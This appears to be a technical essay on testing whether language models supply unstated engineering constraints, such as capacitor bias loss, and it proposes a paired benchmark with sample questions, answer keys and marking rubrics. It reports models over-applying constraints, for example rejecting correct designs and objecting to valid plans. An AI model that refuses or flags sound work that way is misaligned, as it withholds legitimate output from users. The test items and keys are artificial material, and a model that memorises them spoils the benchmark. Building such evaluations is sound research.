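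GPT-5.5 received the requirements, a list of the properties that the catalogues give for each type of part, and an example of the format. It drafted equations and constraints that describe how the parts work together. A designer then corrected the draft, either directly or by asking GPT-5.5 for changes. Finally, a conventional solver searched the catalogues for combinations that satisfied every constraint and offered the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload. The corrected draft had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the wheeled robot, which had more than 20 trillion possible combinations of parts.

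One of the quadcopter's constraints is that it must be able to fly for at least ten minutes:

flight time = 0.80 × battery energy / (hovering power + 5 W)

The factor of 0.80 means that the quadcopter uses only 80 percent of the battery's listed energy. Suppose the battery holds 30 watt-hours and hovering takes 155 watts. The flight time is 9 minutes, which is too short. With the full 30 watt-hours, it would be just over 11 minutes, and the design would pass. Anyone who reads the equation can see the 0.80 and disagree with it. If a model only recommended a battery, nobody could tell whether it had made this allowance.

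For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the same requirements and catalogues and asked it to choose the parts directly. It produced 30 designs, five for each of the three goals on each robot, and the researchers checked them against the finished equations.

| Robot | Satisfied every constraint | Broke at least one | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
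| Wheeled robot | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The seven undetermined designs broke no constraint the researchers could check, but the catalogues lacked some of the data needed for a full check. For example, many of the quadcopter motors that GPT-5.5 chose had no listed continuous power. The model could have relied on peak power instead, which a motor can't sustain. That would be like using a capacitor's nominal value without checking its actual capacitance in the circuit.

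The finished equations are the standard for judging designs, so a design that fails them might still work. GPT-5.5 had not seen the equations' constants when it chose parts directly, and some of those constants came from the researchers' earlier observations of physical robots. A different engineer would have written different equations, as an expert did for the wheeled robot without seeing the first set. Only 29 of the expert's 69 best designs satisfied the finished equations, with another six undetermined. Only 7 of 34 designs from the finished equations satisfied the expert's equations.

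The biggest disagreement was about how long the battery would last. The equations that GPT-5.5 helped write allowed for losses and unusable charge, whereas the expert counted all of the battery's listed energy. The expert seems to have left out a margin that many engineers would include. But the margin may not have come from GPT-5.5, because a designer had revised its draft.

Even by this standard, GPT-5.5 seems to have done poorly when it chose parts directly. None of its 15 designs for the wheeled robot satisfied the equations, whereas about six would have if they had passed as often as the expert's.

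### What changed as the designer corrected the equations

Wilhelm and colleagues also traced how corrections to the wheeled robot's equations changed the designs. They began with the fifth version, the first to include all three goals, and the solver found the 43 best possible designs under it. Under the finished equations, 19 of these broke at least one constraint. The other 24 were still feasible, but the solver could now find a better design for each.

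The sixth version added drag where the rear of the robot touches the floor. The ninth used more cautious values for measured constants, and by then 22 of 32 designs satisfied the finished equations. The final changes came from earlier observations of physical robots. An engineer could infer from general knowledge that the rear contact causes drag, but would have to measure how much.

Wilhelm and colleagues give examples of what a designer might add, such as friction, losses in the drivetrain, or a requirement that parts fit the motor's shaft, but they don't evaluate GPT-5.5's first draft or list what it lacked. Their results show that missing constraints can greatly change a design, but not how many GPT-5.5 can supply without help.

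For the 5-volt supply, a good draft would include these two constraints:

number of capacitors × 22 µF × 0.80 × *b* × 0.85 ≥ 10 µF

air temperature + 3.5 W × thermal resistance ≤ 150 °C

The factors of 0.80 and 0.85 allow for tolerance and temperature, and *b* is the share of capacitance left under DC bias. The solver can't use either constraint until someone supplies *b*, the air temperature and the thermal resistance. Writing out the equations therefore shows which facts are missing.

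But the draft might say only that the number of capacitors times 22 µF must be at least 10 µF. The solver would then choose one capacitor and guarantee that the design satisfies every constraint in the draft. If it was also minimising cost or board area, it would tend to choose a small capacitor, which is likely to lose more capacitance under voltage. A solver can therefore make a missing constraint more harmful, because it optimises within only the constraints it is given.

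One of Wilhelm and colleagues' instructions could make this omission more likely. They told GPT-5.5 to favour properties that catalogues usually list, because the solver can't assess a part without them. That is practical, but parts catalogues typically list a capacitor's nominal value and voltage rating, not its bias loss at 5 volts, so the model could leave out the constraint that decides whether the capacitor is adequate.

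### Who has to think of the constraint

Dumont and colleagues criticise conventional rule checks and simulations because they "only catch issues that the engineer has already anticipated". The newer methods share this limit to different degrees. The table applies my reading of the published descriptions to three faults in the 5-volt supply.

| Method | 10 V capacitor on the 12 V input | 22 µF capacitor that provides 8.8 µF | Regulator that reaches 200 °C | Who has to think of the constraint |
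|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCY | Probably caught | Caught only if the summaries mention bias loss | Possibly caught | The datasheet's writers, AllSpice or the reviewing model |
| DEVICES | Not covered | Not covered | Missed | The writers of the criteria |
| PCBSchemaGen | In the prompt, but apparently not checked | Missed | Missed | Chip makers and the writers of the rules |
| *pcbGPT* | Possibly caught | Possibly caught | Not covered | The datasheet's writers or the reviewing model |
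| Simulation in Nau and colleagues | Missed | Missed | Not covered | Whoever sets the target |
| Equations in Wilhelm and colleagues | Caught if the equations include it | Caught if the equations include it | Caught if the equations include it | GPT-5.5 or the designer |

Datasheets have an advantage over a designer's own rules because they contain knowledge the designer may lack. In the Analog Devices account, the capacitor's manufacturer knew about DC bias loss, but the engineer had never heard of it after 25 years, so he could not have written a rule about it or noticed that a set of equations left it out.

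However, some constraints depend on two datasheets at once. The regulator's datasheet gives the capacitance it needs, and the capacitor's datasheet shows how much capacitance it loses at 5 volts, so neither alone shows that this capacitor is too small for this regulator. DEVICES already makes this kind of comparison for data lines, checking that the voltage one chip sends is high enough for the other to recognise. An engineer could write a similar rule for capacitors if the system could read the bias curve.

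Such a rule would protect every later design, including those by people who don't know about the effect. The manufacturer whose products failed after it switched to a third vendor's capacitor could have written one after the first failure. But the rule would have to take the required capacitance from each regulator's datasheet. If it always required 10 µF of effective capacitance, a supply built around the ADM7150, which needs only 7 µF, would need a second output capacitor just to comply.

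## How to test for unstated engineering constraints

No published test seems to pair engineering questions with and without a hidden component effect such as DC bias loss. A few tests come close, but the flaw is in the text the model reads. Yang and Wang use matched pairs of mechanics problems. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) pairs faulty and correct versions of 120 designs written in RTL, the code that describes a digital chip. Models that reviewed the code rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs.

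*AnalogPortBench* counts correct reports of impossible specifications separately from false ones. For example, one task requires a circuit to keep two currents equal over 1.06 V of output range, but that kind of circuit can do so over at most 1.05 V. Across two reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the task was impossible in 21 of 24 answers to impossible tasks and in only 2 of 300 answers to feasible ones. Haiku 5.5 did so in 18 of 24 and 40 of 300. But only four tasks were impossible, and the instructions told the models that they could declare a task infeasible.

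The test closest in content is *PhysDox* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models to judge plans for measuring body signals. A typical fatal flaw is to record a muscle signal containing frequencies up to 500 Hz with equipment that takes fewer than 1,000 samples a second. Models trailed experts by about 50 percentage points on the six most implicit constraints and by 24 on the six most explicit. The models also objected to about 21 percent of the 232 valid plans. The valid and flawed plans aren't matched pairs, so models could judge them differently for reasons other than the flaw. *PCB-QA* (2026) asks yes-or-no questions about circuit board design files, a format that would suit matched pairs.

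The test below is therefore a proposal, and nobody has run it. It takes the paired method that Li and colleagues used for errands and applies it to the 5-volt supply.

### One question in four versions

The Active version reads:

> A regulator supplies 5 V and needs at least 10 µF at its output under all operating conditions. It is stable with any output capacitor whose series resistance is below 100 mΩ. The output has one 22 µF X5R ceramic capacitor, rated for 10 V, in the smallest package available. Is that enough capacitance? Answer yes or no.

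The Removed version replaces "X5R ceramic" with "aluminium polymer". An aluminium polymer capacitor stores charge across a thin layer of aluminium oxide. The oxide has no permanent dipoles for a steady voltage to hold in place, so the capacitance hardly changes with voltage.

Two more versions each add a ten-word sentence to the Active version. Li and colleagues did this with a question about getting a couch home, adding either that the couch was far too heavy to carry or that it had a light gray fabric cover.

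| Version | Change to the Active text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | No |
| Removed | "Aluminium polymer" replaces "X5R ceramic" | Yes |
| Loss stated | Adds "It loses 60 percent of its capacitance at 5 volts." | No |
| Irrelevant sentence | Adds "It arrives from the factory on reels of 3,000 parts." | No |

If a model fails the Active version but passes when the text states the loss, it can use that fact but didn't supply it. If the sentence about reels helps just as much, the model is probably reacting to the extra text rather than to its content.

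The stated loss has to be large enough to settle the answer without accounting for tolerance. A loss of 50 percent would leave 11 µF, so a model could apply the loss correctly, leave out tolerance, and still answer yes. A loss of 60 percent leaves 8.8 µF, which is too little.

### Making sure that bias loss decides the answer

The Active version requires the same care. The table shows the capacitance a solver would calculate for a ceramic part that keeps 40 percent of its capacitance at 5 V. It applies the tolerance and temperature allowances from the worked example to both parts.

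| What the solver allows for | Ceramic | Polymer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 µF | 22 µF |
| Tolerance and temperature | 15.0 µF | 15.0 µF |
| Bias loss only | 8.8 µF | 22 µF |
| All three | 6.0 µF | 15.0 µF |

A solver gets less than 10 µF only for the ceramic part, and only by allowing for bias loss. A ceramic part that kept 59 percent of its capacitance under bias would make the question unreliable, because it would have 13.0 µF after bias loss alone and 8.8 µF after all three reductions. A model could remember the bias loss, overlook tolerance, and answer yes. Test writers therefore need a real part whose measured curve shows that it keeps 40 percent or less.

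Yang and Wang built similar checks into the program that generates their problems. It rejects a problem if a small change in the numbers would change the kind of answer, with a minimum margin of 5 percent, or if another reasonable reading of the words would change the result. The 8.8 µF figure is 12 percent below the limit, so the capacitor question would pass the margin check.

Engineers should then look for any other reason a model might answer yes or no. The most likely one is series resistance. Polymer capacitors usually have more of it than ceramic ones, and too much can make some regulators unstable. Without the sentence about stability, a careful model might justifiably reject the polymer part because of its resistance, and the test would wrongly record over-application.

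Other details of the question prevent similar problems. It doesn't mention the 12 V input, because if it did, a model could reasonably object that a linear regulator would overheat. The 10 V rating leaves a margin for both parts. The phrase "under all operating conditions" makes clear that the 10 µF is effective capacitance, not the nominal value. The phrase is a slight hint, but both versions contain it. "The smallest package available" can describe either part, whereas a particular package size might exist for only one.

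For the final check, several engineers should answer each version with datasheets open, and none should see two versions of the same question. The test should exclude any question on which they disagree.

### Raising the voltage

A single pair shows only whether the answer changes with the material. If the model is accounting for bias loss, its answer should also change with the voltage, which a voltage sweep can test.

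Suppose the model has to choose the smallest adequate capacitor from 10, 22, 47 and 100 µF, all rated for 16 V. The required nominal value is

nominal value ≥ 10 µF / (0.80 × 0.85 × *b*)

where *b* is again the share left under DC bias. For the polymer part, *b* is about 1, so the answer is at least 14.7 µF at every voltage. The shares for the ceramic part below are invented.

| Output voltage | Share the ceramic keeps | Right ceramic choice | Right polymer choice |
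|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 95% | 22 µF | 22 µF |
| 3.3 V | 75% | 22 µF | 22 µF |
| 5 V | 50% | 47 µF | 22 µF |
| 8 V | 25% | 100 µF | 22 µF |

A model that ignores bias loss will choose 22 µF throughout. One that has only learned "more voltage, more capacitance" will raise the values in both columns. A model that accounts for bias loss will raise only the ceramic value. It may still choose 47 µF where the key has 100 µF, because finding the exact curve requires a datasheet. The direction of the change therefore matters more than the exact value.

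The right answer must stay clear at both ends of the sweep. Li and colleagues varied the name of a shop that supposedly couldn't repair a tyre. The last name on their list was a petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres, so they drew no conclusion from that sweep. A capacitor sweep that reached 15 V would have a similar flaw, since many engineers would reject a 16 V part of either type at that voltage.

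A program could produce the answer key for problems that use real parts. Brantingham and Grover's method finds a suitable combination of capacitors from several hundred parts in less than 10 milliseconds. The key would be only as accurate as the manufacturers' curves in the parts database.

### Marking a complete design

The test also needs an open task, such as designing the whole 12 V to 5 V supply and listing its parts, because the yes-or-no question points the model to the capacitor and ordinary requests don't. One version of the task requires a ceramic output capacitor, and the other requires an aluminium polymer one.

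A study of theoretical physics offers a good model for marking the replies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, wrote 12 questions about quantum field theory and string theory, where published arguments often skip steps that experts consider obvious. They marked each answer at five levels:

1. The conclusion is correct.
2. The answer names the key concept.
3. It connects the concepts in a chain of reasoning.
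4. It supplies the step that experts usually leave out.
5. It adds something useful, such as the limits of the argument (a bonus).

For levels 2 to 4, they wrote separate criteria for each question. One question asks why a symmetry can break only in an infinitely large system. An answer reaches level 2 by naming the main ideas, including quantum tunnelling. It reaches level 3 by explaining that tunnelling mixes the alternative states of a finite system into a single symmetric one. To reach level 4, it has to show that tunnelling becomes exponentially weaker as the system grows, so the mixing disappears in an infinite system.

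The table shows the share of questions on which five of the models met each level.

| Model | Conclusion | Key concept | Reasoning | Omitted step | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 92% | 50% | 42% | 25% | 0% |

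If Yu and colleagues had graded only the conclusions, the first four models would have looked equally good. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 differ only in the last two columns.

The researchers also added a hint to one question, in which the model must reconcile two statements about "anomalies" that seem to conflict because physicists use the word for two different things. The hint was to consider whether the word had the same meaning in both statements. With it, Qwen3.5 rose from 0 levels to 4, but GPT-4.1 fell from 3 to 1. The hint contained no physics, so Qwen3.5 evidently had the knowledge and hadn't used it. All the published averages are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each model answered each question once, so chance may explain some of these changes. The capacitor test could include a similar hint, such as "consider how this capacitor behaves at 5 V", which draws attention to the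 effect without stating it.

This scheme needs two changes for engineering. Its levels build on one another, but a design can contain the right parts without any explanation. It also gives a bonus for wider context, which would encourage irrelevant caveats. It should instead score separately whether the reply mentions the bias loss, quantifies it and acts on it, and penalize caveats that don't apply.

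| Reply | Mentions | Quantifies | Acts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 22 µF ceramic, no comment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 22 µF ceramic, "capacitance may fall under voltage" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 22 µF ceramic, calculates that 6 µF remains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two 22 µF ceramics, no comment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two 22 µF ceramics, calculates that 12 µF remains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two 22 µF polymers "to allow for bias loss" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

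The marks should stay separate, because a total would rank the third reply above the fourth, although only the fourth reply's circuit works. Liu and colleagues' study of medical sensing plans also supports separating them. It examined 76 fatal flaws that the best-performing setup had missed. The model ignored 41 of them and identified the other 35 but treated them as minor.

The penalty shouldn't apply to a true and important caveat, such as a warning that the regulator will overheat. Engineers should agree in advance on which caveats apply to each version, and the marker should be able to accept valid ones the engineers missed.

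Each version also needs its own rubric. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a judge given only the Active constraint marked nearly every correct Removed answer wrong. A simple program can score the yes-or-no questions without a judge.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models answer many such pairs. Model A respects the constraint in 95 percent of Active answers but in 60 percent of Removed ones. Model B respects it in 85 percent of Active answers and 10 percent of Removed ones.

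| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

A test with only Active questions would rank A first by 10 points, although B is much better at telling when bias loss matters.

That doesn't always make B the better choice. In 100 Active and 100 Removed requests, A misses 5 constraints and over-applies 60, while B misses 15 and over-applies 10. A makes 10 fewer dangerous errors and 50 more wasteful ones, so it costs less overall if a missed constraint costs more than five times as much as a needless precaution. That is easily true if the precaution is a capacitor worth a few cents and missing the constraint would ruin a $50 board.

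If the constraint applies in only 10 of every 100 requests, A makes 1 fewer dangerous error but 45 more wasteful ones, so A is better only if a dangerous error is more than 45 times as bad as a wasteful one. That still holds when the waste is a cheap capacitor, but it might not when the waste is an unnecessary heatsink or a larger enclosure.

### Twenty constraints at once

Many designs depend on more than the ten constraints in the earlier calculation. If a model meets each of *n* constraints with probability *r*, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability *r*ⁿ. For 20 constraints at 95 percent each, that is

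0.95²⁰ = 0.36

So almost two thirds of the designs would miss at least one constraint.

| Reliability on each constraint | All 20 met |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent. If a model's mistakes all fell in the same 5 percent of designs, the other 95 percent would meet every constraint, but if they were spread as widely as possible, every design could contain one. Results for single constraints can't distinguish these cases, so the test should include some complete designs with many constraints and report how often a model meets them all.

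Confirming high reliability also takes many trials. If a model makes no mistakes in 59 independent trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. Showing 99.5 percent reliability with the same confidence takes about 600 trials without a mistake.

### How many pairs and how many repeats

With 100 scenarios, Li and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's selectivity at 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.70. That is precise enough to distinguish models A and B, and 25 pairs would probably suffice for a gap that large. But 100 scenarios are too few to rank models that score within a few points of each other. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many scenarios.

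The pairs should cover different constraints, such as voltage ratings, heat, tolerance and connector currents, because a hundred variations on the ceramic capacitor would mostly test one piece of knowledge. Yang and Wang's 30 pairs use only five basic designs, and one of those designs accounts for 8 of the 12 flaws that three recent models failed to reject. *RTLReviewBench* uses only one pair from each original task for a similar reason. Even so, six of its 120 pairs accounted for half of all the missed bugs, and its main results exclude them. Engineers should recheck any question that nearly every model fails, because the question may be wrong.

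Repeating a question shows whether a model's answer is stable, but it doesn't replace having more questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95 percent of the questions in CORE-100 right in at least five of seven attempts, and it got those same questions right in all seven, so more attempts would have added almost nothing. Answers to open design questions will probably vary more, so those questions need more repeats.

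Some of the repeats should take place on different days. In Yang and Wang's first three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems. In another run, begun about a day after the first set of tests, it rejected only 12, although the prompts and the model's reported name hadn't changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or its answers vary that much between runs.

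### Keeping the answers out of training data

Models can learn a public test's answers in training, as they apparently did with the car-wash puzzle. To guard against this, Yang and Wang keep a private set of problems generated with new numbers, and they plan to put a canary string in every file they release. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that developers can use, if they choose, to filter the file out of their training data.

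Even with new numbers, a model could get full marks on both versions of the capacitor question without considering the voltage, by learning that the answer is "no" for X5R and "yes" for polymer. The test should therefore include ceramic capacitors that are adequate. If the regulator needed only 3 µF, for example, one 22 µF X5R part would be enough even with 6.0 µF left, and a model that had learned to reject X5R would get this wrong. The sweep also makes this shortcut less useful, because the right ceramic value depends on the voltage.

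If a model scored much higher on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, that would suggest it had seen the public ones.

### A baseline from working engineers

Many engineers apparently overlook bias loss, so a pA of 0.85 on this question might be better than ordinary practice. The same score on voltage ratings would probably be alarming.

The baseline should come from engineers who do ordinary design work and didn't check the questions. They shouldn't know that the test is about hidden constraints, and each should see only one version of a question, because anyone who saw both would quickly guess its purpose. If five engineers answered each version of 100 question pairs, at three minutes an answer, the work would take 50 hours in total. The open designs would take far longer, so a baseline for those might have to cover only a few.

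Engineers and models should take the test once from memory and once with datasheets and their usual tools, with different questions each time. Engineers rarely choose a capacitor without looking anything up, so testing only from memory would favor models, which have read far more datasheets than any person. Testing with tools would also show which of them think to check the capacitor's bias curve.
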